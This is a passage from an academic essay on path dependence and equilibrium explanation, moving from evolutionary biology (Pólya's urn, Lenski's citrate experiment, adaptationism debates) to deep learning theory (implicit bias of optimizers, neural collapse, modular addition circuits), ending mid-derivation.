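Early draws affect the outcome most, though the probabilities alone don't show this. Someone who learns only that the first ball drawn was red should expect a final red share of two thirds, and so should someone who learns only that the hundredth was red, because a red ball at any point is equally good evidence that the run favours red. But forcing the first draw to be red raises the expected share from one half to two thirds, while forcing the hundredth to be red raises it only to about 50.5 percent. Eric Desjardins, in *Historicity in biology*, requires that outcomes can diverge and that they depend causally on the past. The urn shows why he needs both conditions, since a fact about the route can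 be good evidence about the outcome while hardly affecting it.

### Four ways an equilibrium explanation falls short

Some systems have several separate end states. Sober describes a gene with two versions, A and a, in a species whose members each carry two copies. Suppose animals with two copies of A have a fitness of 1.0, those with two copies of a have 0.9, and those with one of each have 0.8. If mating is random and A makes up a share p of all copies, the average fitness of A is 0.8 + 0.2p and that of a is 0.9 − 0.1p. These are equal when p is one third. A takes over if its share starts above one third and dies out if it starts below, even though animals with two copies of A are the fittest.

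To explain why only a remains in such a population, a biologist needs to know which side of one third the population started on and whether it later crossed by chance. She may not realise this because, as Sober points out, once one version has taken over, no animals with one copy of each are left, so their lower fitness can't be observed. The population then looks just like one in which a was always the better version.

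In other cases, the equally good end states are connected. A ball dropped into a level gutter rolls to the bottom but may stop anywhere along the gutter's length. If the ball is pushed sideways, the gutter's sides return it to the bottom, but nothing reverses a push along the gutter. To explain exactly where the ball stopped, we therefore need to know every push along the gutter.

Sober raises this possibility for Parker's dung flies. Parker treated the time for searching and guarding as fixed. If the times for searching, mating and guarding all evolved together, several combinations might be equally good. Selection could then explain why the flies have one of the best combinations, but not why they have that particular one. Chance changes might have moved them from one good combination to another.

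The system may also not have settled yet. Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* growing since 1988. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist twenty years earlier might have predicted that they would reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. They were still adapting after 61,500 generations. To explain the fitness of a population that is still adapting, we need to know where it started, how long it has been evolving and how fast.

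Finally, the optimum may move. Suppose that selection closes 2 percent of the gap between a trait and its optimum in each generation, and that the optimum then moves by 0.1 units. The gap stops growing when 2 percent of it equals 0.1, so the trait stays 5 units behind. If θ(t) is the optimum t generations ago and selection closes a share c of the gap each time, the present trait is a weighted average of past optima:

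x = cθ(1) + c(1 − c)θ(2) + c(1 − c)²θ(3) + …

When c is 2 percent, the optima from more than 200 generations ago together have less than 2 percent of the weight, so this explanation must include recent history but can leave out ancient history. In contrast, a push along the gutter has the same effect on the final position however long ago it happened.

### Gould and Lewontin's attack

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that their colleagues were ignoring history. Their paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, begins with the domes of St Mark's in Venice, which rest on rounded arches. Any dome on such arches has spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces left where two arches meet at a right angle. Mosaics fill the spandrels of St Mark's so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

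Gould and Lewontin thought that adaptationists, who explain most traits by natural selection, often made the visitor's mistake. Adaptationists would divide an animal into separate traits and propose an advantage for each. If the evidence refuted one proposal, they would invent another, without considering that the trait might be a by-product of something else.

Another of their objections is about path dependence. Related species often solve the same problem in different ways, and we may have no reason to think one solution is better. A lineage may have started in one direction by accident, and selection then improved what was there. Sober discusses Lewontin's example of Indian rhinoceroses, which have one horn, and African ones, which have two. Selection might explain why all rhinoceroses have horns, but not why the number differs.

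As Sober notes, Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection was the most important cause of evolution. They objected to optimality explanations that omit the other causes. This objection is strongest when the fact to be explained is a difference between two adequate designs.

Gould later asked what would happen if the history of life were replayed from an early point, and he thought the result would be very different. *Replaying Evolution*, in American Scientist, quotes his opponent Simon Conway Morris as saying that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." An equilibrium explanation can leave out history entirely only if every route leads to the same destination.

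### How the order of mutations can matter

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty separated two ideas in Gould's thought experiment. The first is that a lineage may reach different outcomes from the same starting point, and the second is that it may do so because its ancestors were different. Whales and fish illustrate the second idea. Whales beat their tails up and down because they descend from land mammals whose backbones bent that way, while most fish swing theirs from side to side.

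Beatty bases the first idea on the order in which mutations occur. Two populations with identical ancestors and environments will get different mutations at different times, and the effect of one mutation often depends on which others are already present.

The order in which mutations arise can affect which one a population keeps, as an invented example shows. Suppose bacteria can acquire two mutations, A and B, and their fitness is 1.00 with neither, 1.05 with only A, 1.04 with only B, and 1.02 with both. If A spreads through the population first, adding B lowers fitness from 1.05 to 1.02, so selection removes B. If B spreads first, adding A lowers fitness from 1.04 to 1.02, so selection removes A. Two populations with the same ancestors, surroundings and possible mutations can therefore end up different, one with a fitness of 1.05 and the other remaining at 1.04.

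In Pólya's urn, by contrast, if there are 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the chances of future draws are the same whatever order the balls went in. So a process can be path dependent even when the order of events doesn't matter, though in Beatty's cases it does.

### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

Lenski's bacteria let biologists run a small version of Gould's experiment. The twelve populations descend from a single bacterium and live in identical flasks, where a small amount of glucose limits their growth. The liquid also contains citrate, another possible food, but *E. coli* normally can't live on it when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) calls this inability a defining trait of the species.

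For more than 30,000 generations, no population could use the citrate, although each had produced billions of mutations. One population could by generation 31,500, and Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one after 30 years.

One population in twelve is weak evidence of path dependence. Using citrate may require a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the flasks at any time, in which case the outcome was chance. Or it may require a more ordinary mutation that works only after certain others have occurred. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these possibilities by reviving bacteria frozen at different points in the successful population's history and letting them evolve again. If earlier mutations were needed,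 bacteria from later generations should be more likely to evolve the ability, whereas the starting generation should make no difference if the cause was one rare mutation.

No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often, which indicated that some preparatory change had occurred by generation 20,000. This change raised the rate of mutation to citrate use without raising mutation rates in general.

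These results show that the odds of producing a citrate user depended on what had already happened in the population, even with the same food and the same kind of flask. This comes close to directly testing the probability claim that defines path dependence. The results don't show that the ancestor could never have produced a citrate user in one step. If each cell had an independent chance of one in 2.8 trillion of doing so, a test of 8.4 trillion cells would still have found no citrate user about 5 percent of the time.

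Ereshefsky uses the citrate experiment to argue that mutation order is important in evolution. The replays support part of this argument, because an earlier preparatory change made the later one more likely. They don't show what would have happened if the preparatory mutations themselves had arisen in a different order. To find out, researchers would have to put the same mutations into the ancestor in several orders and compare the results.

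Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the usual reading of the experiment. In 2016, they and Dustin Van Hofwegen grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured using citrate, and the bacteria repeatedly evolved the ability within about 100 generations. This suggests that the ability isn't especially hard to evolve, but it doesn't refute the replay results, because the conditions were different. Lenski's bacteria got fresh glucose every day, so a slight ability to use citrate helped them much less. The same trait can be path-dependent in one environment and nearly inevitable in another, so the definition has to specify the final conditions.

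### The biological optimality fallacy

In *Mathematical Explanation and the Biological Optimality Fallacy*, Wakil and Justus (2017) accuse some philosophers of assuming that a trait exists because it is mathematically optimal. Their examples are cicadas and honeycombs, which philosophers have used to argue that mathematics is indispensable to some biological explanations and that we should therefore believe in mathematical objects.

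Some North American cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime, which may help the insects avoid predators whose numbers peak every few years. If a predator peaks every four years, a cicada with a 12-year cycle could meet the peak at every emergence, but one with a 13-year cycle would meet it only every 52 years.

A grid of regular hexagons divides a flat surface into equal areas using the least total length of wall. A square grid with cells of area one needs a wall length of 2 per cell, while a hexagonal grid needs only about 1.86. Bees that build hexagonal honeycombs therefore use about 7 percent less wall than they would with squares.

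Wakil and Justus object that neither calculation shows that these advantages drove selection. For the cicadas, we would need evidence that their ancestors had various cycle lengths, that suitable predators or competitors existed, and that meeting them less often left the cicadas with more descendants. Even then, the argument from primes wouldn't explain why some cicadas take 13 years and others 17. For the bees, the physics of wax may offer a rival explanation. A paper by Karihaloo, Zhang and Wang, which Wakil and Justus cite, describes how round cells turn into rounded hexagons. Selection may have favoured bees that packed their cells tightly, without builders of hexagonal cells ever competing against builders of square ones.

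This criticism is fair when an optimality argument relies only on mathematics. It is much weaker against Parker, whose measurements showed that the supposed advantage was real.

### Testing for an optimum

Orzack and Sober answer the complaint that adaptationists can always invent another story by pointing out that people can also invent endless stories in which selection was unimportant. If the ability to invent such stories made adaptationism untestable, it would also make its main rival untestable, namely the view that several causes of evolution matter about equally.

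Adaptationism, as the term is used here, is the claim that natural selection is enough to explain a trait and that the trait is the best available. It is stronger than the claim that selection played some role in the trait's evolution, or that selection was an important cause. The sickle-cell gene shows why the difference matters. Where malaria is present, people with one copy of the gene are better off than people with two copies or none. Selection keeps the gene common, but it can't give everyone exactly one copy, because two parents with one copy each can have children with two or none. An equilibrium explanation therefore works here even though the population never reaches the optimum, in which everyone has one copy.

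Orzack and Sober require two tests to establish the strongest claim. The model's numerical prediction has to fit the data by ordinary statistical standards, and individuals have to fit it equally well, because an average can match the prediction while every individual does something else. In 1994 they could find only two sets of studies that had collected the data these tests need.

One study was on digger wasps in New Hampshire. A female either digs her own nest or enters one that another female has dug, and she makes about a dozen such choices in her six weeks of adult life. The model predicted what mix of digging and entering would be stable. The observed mix didn't differ significantly from the prediction, and individual females didn't differ significantly from each other. The model could have failed this test, and it did fail for wasps in Michigan.

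This is a good answer to the charge that adaptationists can't be proved wrong, but it doesn't settle whether an outcome depended on its history. A population could pass both tests even if it would have reached a different stable mix from another starting point. Orzack and Sober also accept that a trait may have become optimal in a different environment or in an ancestral species. To learn whether other histories would have led to the same outcome, biologists need to replay evolution or compare several populations with different pasts.

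### Putting history into the constraints

Defenders of optimality models can also say that the models' constraints already contain history. A biologist modeling how whales swim takes their inherited backbone as given and asks which stroke is best with that backbone, not which is best among all the ways of swimming an engineer might invent. The model then includes millions of years of mammalian history as a single fact about which way the backbone bends. Orzack and Sober similarly say that a model of a wasp's sex ratio can take the physical demands of flight for granted.

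This works if the constraint contains everything in the past that still affects the odds. Once we know that an urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the order of the draws tells us nothing more about where the share will settle. If K is the constraint, the condition is

Pr(O | F, K and R) = Pr(O | F and K)

for every route R that is consistent with K. This resembles Potochnik's requirement that adding an omitted cause should barely change the probability of the outcome.

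But the constraint also needs explaining. Whales beat their tails up and down while sharks swing theirs from side to side mostly because their backbones differ, which raises the question of how their ancestors came to differ. There is also a risk of choosing the constraint to fit the result. A biologist who sees that a trait isn't optimal can always suppose that some inherited limit kept it from improving. That would bring back Gould and Lewontin's complaint, so the biologist needs separate evidence for the limit.

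In Lenski's bacteria, the constraint would be that only cells with certain earlier mutations are likely to evolve citrate use. Nobody had good evidence for this constraint until researchers replayed the bacteria's history. Ten years later, Leon and colleagues wrote that biologists still didn't fully know which earlier events had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

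## What a loss function fixes in a network and what it leaves open

Biologists had to replay the evolution of Lenski's bacteria to learn what citrate use depended on, but the designers of a neural network choose nearly everything that determines how it turns out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. The learning rule includes the random initial weights and settings such as the step size. Someone who claims to derive a circuit "from the loss alone" may be using several of these ingredients.

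### What "from the loss alone" can mean

Taken literally, the loss is only a rule for scoring outputs. Designers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm described earlier, both for networks that predict the next word and for ones that recognize handwritten digits, so nobody could work out a network's circuits from this rule alone.

The loss and the data together determine the best outputs. Suppose that in the training text "salt and" comes before "pepper" 80 percent of the time and before "vinegar" the other 20 percent. If a network gives "pepper" a probability of p and "vinegar" the rest, its average loss on this phrase is

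−0.8 × ln(p) − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.8, so a network that minimizes it must match the frequencies in the text. We can predict this without knowing anything about the network, except that it can tell this phrase from others. But we can't predict what the network does with phrases missing from the data, or how it arrives at 0.8.

The architecture determines which weights could produce these outputs, and a penalty on large weights ranks those weights. All of this is part of the training objective, and "the loss alone" can't reasonably include anything beyond that objective.

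An explanation can cite the optimizer (the rule for changing the weights) as well as the objective without including any history, just as someone can say that friction slows a ball without describing a particular ball's descent. It includes history when it cites the actual initial weights or the order of the training data.

### The same function from different circuits

Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. Let a and b be 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, and let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 when it isn't. Each of these formulas describes a network with two hidden neurons that does the task:

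relu(a + b) − 2 × relu(a + b − 1)

relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

The first network counts the switches that are on and cancels the count if it reaches two. The second has one neuron that is active when only a is on and another that is active when only b is on. Someone can work out the right outputs from the data without knowing which circuit computes them. The data fix the function only for the inputs they contain, so the two networks can differ on other inputs. With both switches set halfway, at 0.5, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

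The same gap exists in modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes weights that do the task without the wave-like patterns found in trained networks, and uses a margin argument to explain why training favours those patterns.

Some differences between networks don't need explaining. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the order of the weights but not the circuit. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders, and the initial weights largely determine which one we get. A predicted circuit should therefore count as correct if it matches the trained network once the neurons are relabelled.

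### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows what an objective leaves open has only two weights. It multiplies its input by w1 and then multiplies the result by w2. Suppose we train it on one example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, and use the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(w1w2 − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever w1w2 = 1. The weights could be 1 and 1, 2 and ½, 100 and 0.01, or the negatives of any of these pairs. These solutions form a curve with two branches, each like the ball's level gutter. The loss fixes what the network computes, but not where on the curve its weights lie.

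To find out where they end up, we can use gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then change at the rates

dw1/dt = (1 − w1w2) × w2

dw2/dt = (1 − w1w2) × w1

The rate of change of w1² is 2w1 times the first line, and that of w2² is 2w2 times the second. Both equal 2(1 − w1w2)w1w2, so w1² − w2² never changes.

If training starts at (2, 0), this difference is 4. At the end w2 must equal 1/w1, so

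w1² − 1/w1² = 4

The solution is w1² = 2 + √5, which puts the network near (2.06, 0.49). If training starts at (0.1, 0.1), the difference is zero and the network ends at (1, 1). Both networks compute the same function, so the objective can't explain why one has a first weight about four times as large as its second. The only fact we need from the starting point to explain this is the difference. A network that starts at (2.24, 1) also has a difference of about 4, so it ends near (2.06, 0.49).

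Real gradient descent takes steps of finite size η, and each step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²(w1w2 − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, the first step from (2, 0) reduces the difference from 4 to 3.96, and later steps reduce it by less because the error is smaller, so the starting point still largely determines the result. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) uses a version of this conservation rule for networks with many layers, with matrices in place of the two weights.

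### Adding a weight penalty

Now suppose we add a penalty of strength λ:

L = ½(w1w2 − 1)² + (λ/2)(w1² + w2²)

The sum of the squared weights is 2 at (1, 1) and about 4.47 at (2.06, 0.49). The penalty therefore tilts the gutter towards the point where the weights are equal. At a minimum the slope is zero for both weights, which requires

(1 − w1w2) × w2 = λw1

(1 − w1w2) × w1 = λw2

If neither weight is zero, dividing one equation by the other gives w1² = w2². The weights can't have opposite signs, because 1 − w1w2 would then be positive, but the equations would make it equal −λ. So the weights are equal, and w1² = 1 − λ. When λ is below 1, the only minima are where both weights equal √(1 − λ) or both equal −√(1 − λ). With λ at 0.1, the weights are both about 0.95 or both about −0.95, and the output is 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty makes it slightly less accurate.

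The slope is also zero at (0, 0), but this is a saddle, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Training ends at the positive minimum if w1 + w2 starts out positive, at the negative minimum if it starts out negative, and at the saddle only if the two weights exactly cancel at the start. History now determines only the sign of the finished weights, which makes no difference to the output, so the objective explains everything about them that we would want explained.

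This takes time, however. Under gradient flow, the penalty shrinks w1² − w2² in proportion to exp(−2λt), where t is roughly the number of steps times the step size. With λ at 0.0005, a common setting for image classifiers, and a step size of 0.1, the difference takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If a network trained for only 1,000 steps, its weights would still reflect their starting values, even though its objective has only two minima.

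### Implicit bias

A training algorithm can also tend toward some solutions over others that are equally good under the objective, a tendency called its implicit bias. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out gradient descent's bias for a simple classifier with a list of weights w. The classifier multiplies each number describing an example by the matching weight and adds the results. It labels the example positive if the total is positive, and negative otherwise.

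Let m be this total for a positive example, and minus the total for a negative one, so that m is positive whenever the classifier is right. The logistic loss on the example is

ln(1 + exp(−m))

The data are *separable* if some choice of weights gets every example right. Doubling those weights doubles every m and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow without limit in any direction that separates the data.

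Suppose the positive examples are at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the negative ones are at (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The margin of a direction is the smallest m when w has length 1. It is 0.5 for the direction (1, 0), which gives no weight to the second number, and about 1.41 for the diagonal direction, which weights both numbers equally. If w has length 10, the average loss is about 0.003 in the first direction and less than a millionth on the diagonal. But if w has length 30 in the first direction, the loss is lower than on the diagonal at length 10. We therefore can't predict from the objective alone which direction training will lead to, because the loss can get as close to zero as we like in either.

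Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest margin, which here is the diagonal. An example with a large m has almost no effect on the gradient. If m is 5 for one example and 15 for another, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step. So as the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary determine the direction of training. The initial weights matter less and less because they become a negligible part of the total. After t steps,

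w(t) = ŵ × ln(t) + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the widest-margin direction, and for almost all separable data the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. This holds from any starting point and for any small enough step size.

In the two-weight network without a penalty, the starting weights permanently affect the result because training stops at a finite distance from them. The logistic classifier's weights instead keep growing until their starting values hardly matter. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) draws the same contrast between losses with a finite minimum and the logistic loss.

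The weights grow very slowly, though. After t training steps, the distance from the widest-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln(t), so it takes a million steps to halve the distance that remained after 1,000. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so training can seem finished long before the direction has settled. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier, it made errors on only 0.07 percent of the training images by the 400th pass through the data. Between then and the 4,000th pass, the size of its weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5.

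The shape of the loss also matters. Soudry and colleagues report that gradient descent doesn't reach the widest margin if the loss on correct examples falls too slowly as m grows. Two losses with the same right answers can therefore lead to different weights.

### Other optimizers choose other margins

Many researchers train networks with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam does not reach the same solution as gradient descent.

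An example with one positive point at (3, 1) and one negative point at (−3, −1) shows why. The gradient is always three times as large for the first weight, so gradient descent ends with a first weight three times the second. Adam moves both weights at about the same speed and ends with them equal. Both classifiers get the training points right, but for a new point at (1, −2), the gradient descent classifier gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, and the Adam classifier gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is negative. The training objective leaves open both the network's weights and what it computes on new inputs.

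Adam's solution has the widest margin too, if we measure the size of w by its largest weight instead of its length. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves a result of this kind for classifiers without hidden layers. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to some networks with hidden layers, if the step size decreases during training. It also shows that Muon, a newer optimizer, maximizes a third kind of margin, which depends on how far each layer's weight matrix can stretch its input.

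Even the batch size can affect which solution training reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam maximizes the same margin as gradient descent when it processes one example at a time, but not when it processes all of them at every step.

The results are also weaker for networks with hidden layers. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) explains that training generally reaches a stationary point of the margin problem, where, to a first approximation, no small change to the weights improves the margin. A different arrangement of the weights might have a wider margin, in which case the initial weights can affect which arrangement the network reaches.

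So when a classifier is trained without a weight penalty, an explanation that relies on a margin can't come from the loss alone. The optimizer is also a difference-maker, because its rule for moving the weights helps determine where they end up. In the bowl example, friction made the ball stop but didn't affect where it came to rest. We can still leave out the particular trajectory, as Soudry and colleagues do, but we have to say which optimizer was used.

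Adding a very small penalty on weight size can make the objective itself determine which solution is chosen. Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosset and others, who showed that as a penalty on a chosen measure of weight size shrinks towards zero, the best solution approaches the one with the widest margin under that measure. The explanation then no longer depends on the optimizer's bias towards particular solutions, but it assumes that the optimizer finds the best one.

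### Neural collapse

The cleanest equilibrium explanation in deep learning concerns the last layer of an image classifier. The earlier layers turn each image into a feature vector h, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. The last layer has a weight vector for each class. It scores each class by taking the dot product of that class's weight vector with h, then picks the class with the highest score.

Researchers often continue training after a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that four things happen during this phase:

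1. The feature vectors of all the training images in a class move towards their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all the images, become equally long and form equal angles with each other.
3. The weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network simply picks the class whose mean is nearest.

We can calculate the angles. Let u1 to uK be the K class means, rescaled to length 1. They add up to zero, because we measured them from their overall average. If every pair has the same cosine c, then

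0 = |u1 + … + uK|² = K + K(K − 1)c

and so

c = −1/(K − 1)

Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For ten classes, the cosine between any two is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. This shape is called a simplex. No arrangement can have every pair further apart, because the squared length on the left would then be negative.

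Because the K class means add up to zero, the average cosine between pairs of them must be −1/(K − 1) once they are equally long. The discovery was that with ten classes, the cosine of each of the 45 pairs approaches −1/9, not just their average.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, using three kinds of architecture and many step sizes, then measured the most accurate network for each combination of architecture and dataset. All the networks learned by gradient descent on small random samples, with a penalty on large weights, so these experiments couldn't show whether the optimizer mattered.

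### Deriving the simplex

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposes a simplified model that leaves out the earlier layers and assumes that training can adjust each image's feature vector directly, as if it were another set of weights.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied this model with the objective

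average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

W contains the last layer's weights, H all the feature vectors, and b the constants added to the class scores, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries. They proved that if every class has the same number of images and the feature vectors have at least K entries, every global minimum of this objective has the collapsed geometry.

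This alone wouldn't explain why training produces the geometry, because training might stop somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the feature vectors have more than K entries, every other critical point (a point where the slope is zero) is a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent from a random start almost never settles at such a saddle, so in this model almost every starting point leads to a simplex.

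The two-weight network with a penalty is a small version of this model. W and H multiply each other as w1 and w2 did, and the penalties keep them in proportion. Apart from its minima, the small network's only critical point was the saddle at (0, 0). In this model, the starting point affects only how the whole simplex is rotated, since every rotation has the same loss. It may affect which way the class mean for cats points, but not the angle between the class means for cats and dogs.

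The explanation also shows what would have made a difference, as Woodward requires. Going from ten classes to four changes the cosine from −1/9 to −1/3. The content of the images makes no difference in the model, which doesn't include them. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training a network on random labels, and its features still collapsed.

Zhu and colleagues also trained image classifiers with ordinary gradient descent, Adam and LBFGS. Collapse occurred with all three, so they concluded that it doesn't depend on the training method.

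### What the model leaves out

In a real network, changing the feature vector of one cat image also changes those of other cats and dogs, because the earlier layers process every image with the same weights. Zhu and colleagues reply that a large enough network can produce almost any arrangement of features. That shows the network could reach the simplex, but not that training takes it there.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, describe two criticisms of the model. The first is that features change differently during training in the model than in a full network. The second is that the model penalizes large features, whereas real training penalizes the weights that produce them, and how large those weights need to be depends on the images.

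Their own result deals with part of the second problem. They studied full ResNets (image networks whose layers add their output to their input) and transformers (the architecture behind most language models), both with a weight penalty. They proved that the best possible weights for such a network produce nearly collapsed features, and that the collapse gets closer to exact as the network gets deeper. The result covers real architectures without assuming free features, but it doesn't show that training finds the best weights.

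The data can matter more in shallow networks. *CÆNL* (2026) reports Hong and Ling's finding that whether such a network collapses depends on its architecture and the data's signal-to-noise ratio.

Neural collapse also explains very little about how a network recognizes anything. The derivation does explain why the last layer picks the nearest class mean. But a network that has memorized random labels has the same geometry as one that has learned to tell cats from dogs. The circuits that differ between the two networks must be in the earlier layers, which the model leaves out. The collapse also occurs on training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of new images do not collapse in the same way.

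### Depth, weight decay and too many classes

Garrod and colleagues studied the case where the free features pass through several weight matrices before reaching the output, with no weight penalty. With two matrices and at least six classes, or three or more matrices and at least four classes, other arrangements have a wider margin than the simplex. The simplex is still a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it.

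These alternatives use fewer dimensions. A simplex for ten classes spreads the weights of each layer over nine directions. If the network uses only two, each can be stronger for the same total size of weights. Every further layer multiplies this advantage. With four matrices, the two-direction network's outputs are about 20 times as large as the simplex network's. As the number of matrices grows without limit, the best arrangement (under some symmetry conditions) places the ten classes evenly around a circle, with neighbours only 36 degrees apart.

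Garrod and colleagues also found that the simplex's basin of attraction shrinks as the number of layers grows, while random initial weights in a very wide network push training back towards the simplex. We therefore can't explain the final geometry of these networks without information about the starting point. Súkeník and colleagues found that depth favours collapse, but in architectures with a different structure and a weight penalty, so whether a deeper network should collapse depends on what its layers do.

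Zhu and colleagues' claim about training methods was also too broad. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Adam with its variant AdamW. Adam adds the weight penalty's gradient to the loss's gradient before rescaling, while AdamW rescales only the loss's gradient and shrinks the weights separately. In about 3,900 training runs, some with other optimizers, networks trained with Adam often collapsed and those trained with AdamW did not.

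The sum of the last layer's weight vectors shows why. It must approach zero for the vectors to form a simplex. Suppose a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. In ordinary gradient descent, an example pushes the correct class's weights up by 0.9 units and each of the other nine down by 0.1, so the sum doesn't change, and the penalty gradually removes whatever sum the initial weights had. But an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient pushes the correct class up by 1 and each of the other nine down by 1, which changes the sum by −8.

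Zhao and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of AdamW, this drift continues until the separate shrinking balances it, leaving a nonzero sum. If the optimizer adds the penalty before taking the signs, as a simplified Adam does, the penalty can eventually reverse some of the signs. The sum can then return to zero if the step size decreases suitably.

This doesn't refute Zhu and colleagues' derivation, because AdamW doesn't follow the slope of the penalized objective and can settle away from that objective's minimum. The derivation explains collapse only in networks whose optimizer brings the objective close to its minimum. When Zhao and colleagues blended the two optimizers in different proportions, the geometry changed smoothly while accuracy on new images stayed about the same. So we can't explain the simplex by saying that a network needs it to perform well.

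Language models don't meet the conditions of the original derivation. A simplex with K corners needs at least K − 1 dimensions, and a language model chooses between far more words than its feature vectors have dimensions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) reports that when there are too many classes for a simplex, features still collapse, but into other shapes. In three dimensions, for example, six points spread out as far as possible lie at the corners of an octahedron, with some pairs at right angles and others opposite. Some words also occur much more often than others, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how unequal frequencies change the geometry. Predicting the angles between words in a language model would therefore require knowing how often each word follows each context and how many dimensions the model has.

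## Two structures derived from the task: modular addition and belief states

Neural collapse concerns only a network's last layer, but for one small task, modular addition, researchers have derived what every neuron in a network should do. Modular addition is the clock-face addition mentioned earlier. On a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1, one adds two numbers and subtracts p if the total is p or more. On a five-hour clock, 2 + 4 = 1. The network receives two numbers a and b, scores every possible answer c, and picks the one with the highest score.

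In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition. According to Morwani and colleagues, training consistently produced the same method, which treats adding a number as rotating around a circle.

### Adding by turning a circle

If the numbers 0 to 4 are spaced evenly around a circle, like hours on a clock, adding 2 to a number moves it two fifths of the way round. On a clock with p hours, a network can store the position of a number a as the values of two waves, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where the frequency k is the whole number of times each wave repeats in one trip round the clock. Frequencies k and p − k give the same pair of waves except that the sine changes sign, so when p is odd there are (p − 1)/2 different nonzero frequencies. A five-hour clock has two, and a 71-hour clock has 35.

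The circuit gives answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When c is correct, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. When p is prime, every wrong answer scores less than 1. These are the scores for 2 + 4 on the five-hour clock:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
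| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the nearest wrong answers score only 0.69 lower. Averaging the two frequencies widens the gap to 1.25. Averaging helps even more on a 71-hour clock, where a single frequency leaves a gap of only 0.004 and the average of all 35 leaves a gap of 1.01.

The network also needs a way to get a + b inside the cosine, since its inputs are two separate numbers. Morwani and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each number has its own input slot, so a neuron has one weight u_a for each possible first number, one weight v_b for each second number, and one weight w_c for each answer. It adds this to the score of c:

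(u_a + v_b)² × w_c

Squaring produces the product 2u_a v_b. Suppose u and v are waves of the same frequency, shifted by the angles θ_u and θ_v, which are their phases. Writing ω for 2πk/p, we get

2cos(ωa + θ_u)cos(ωb + θ_v) = cos(ω(a + b) + θ_u + θ_v) + cos(ω(a − b) + θ_u − θ_v)

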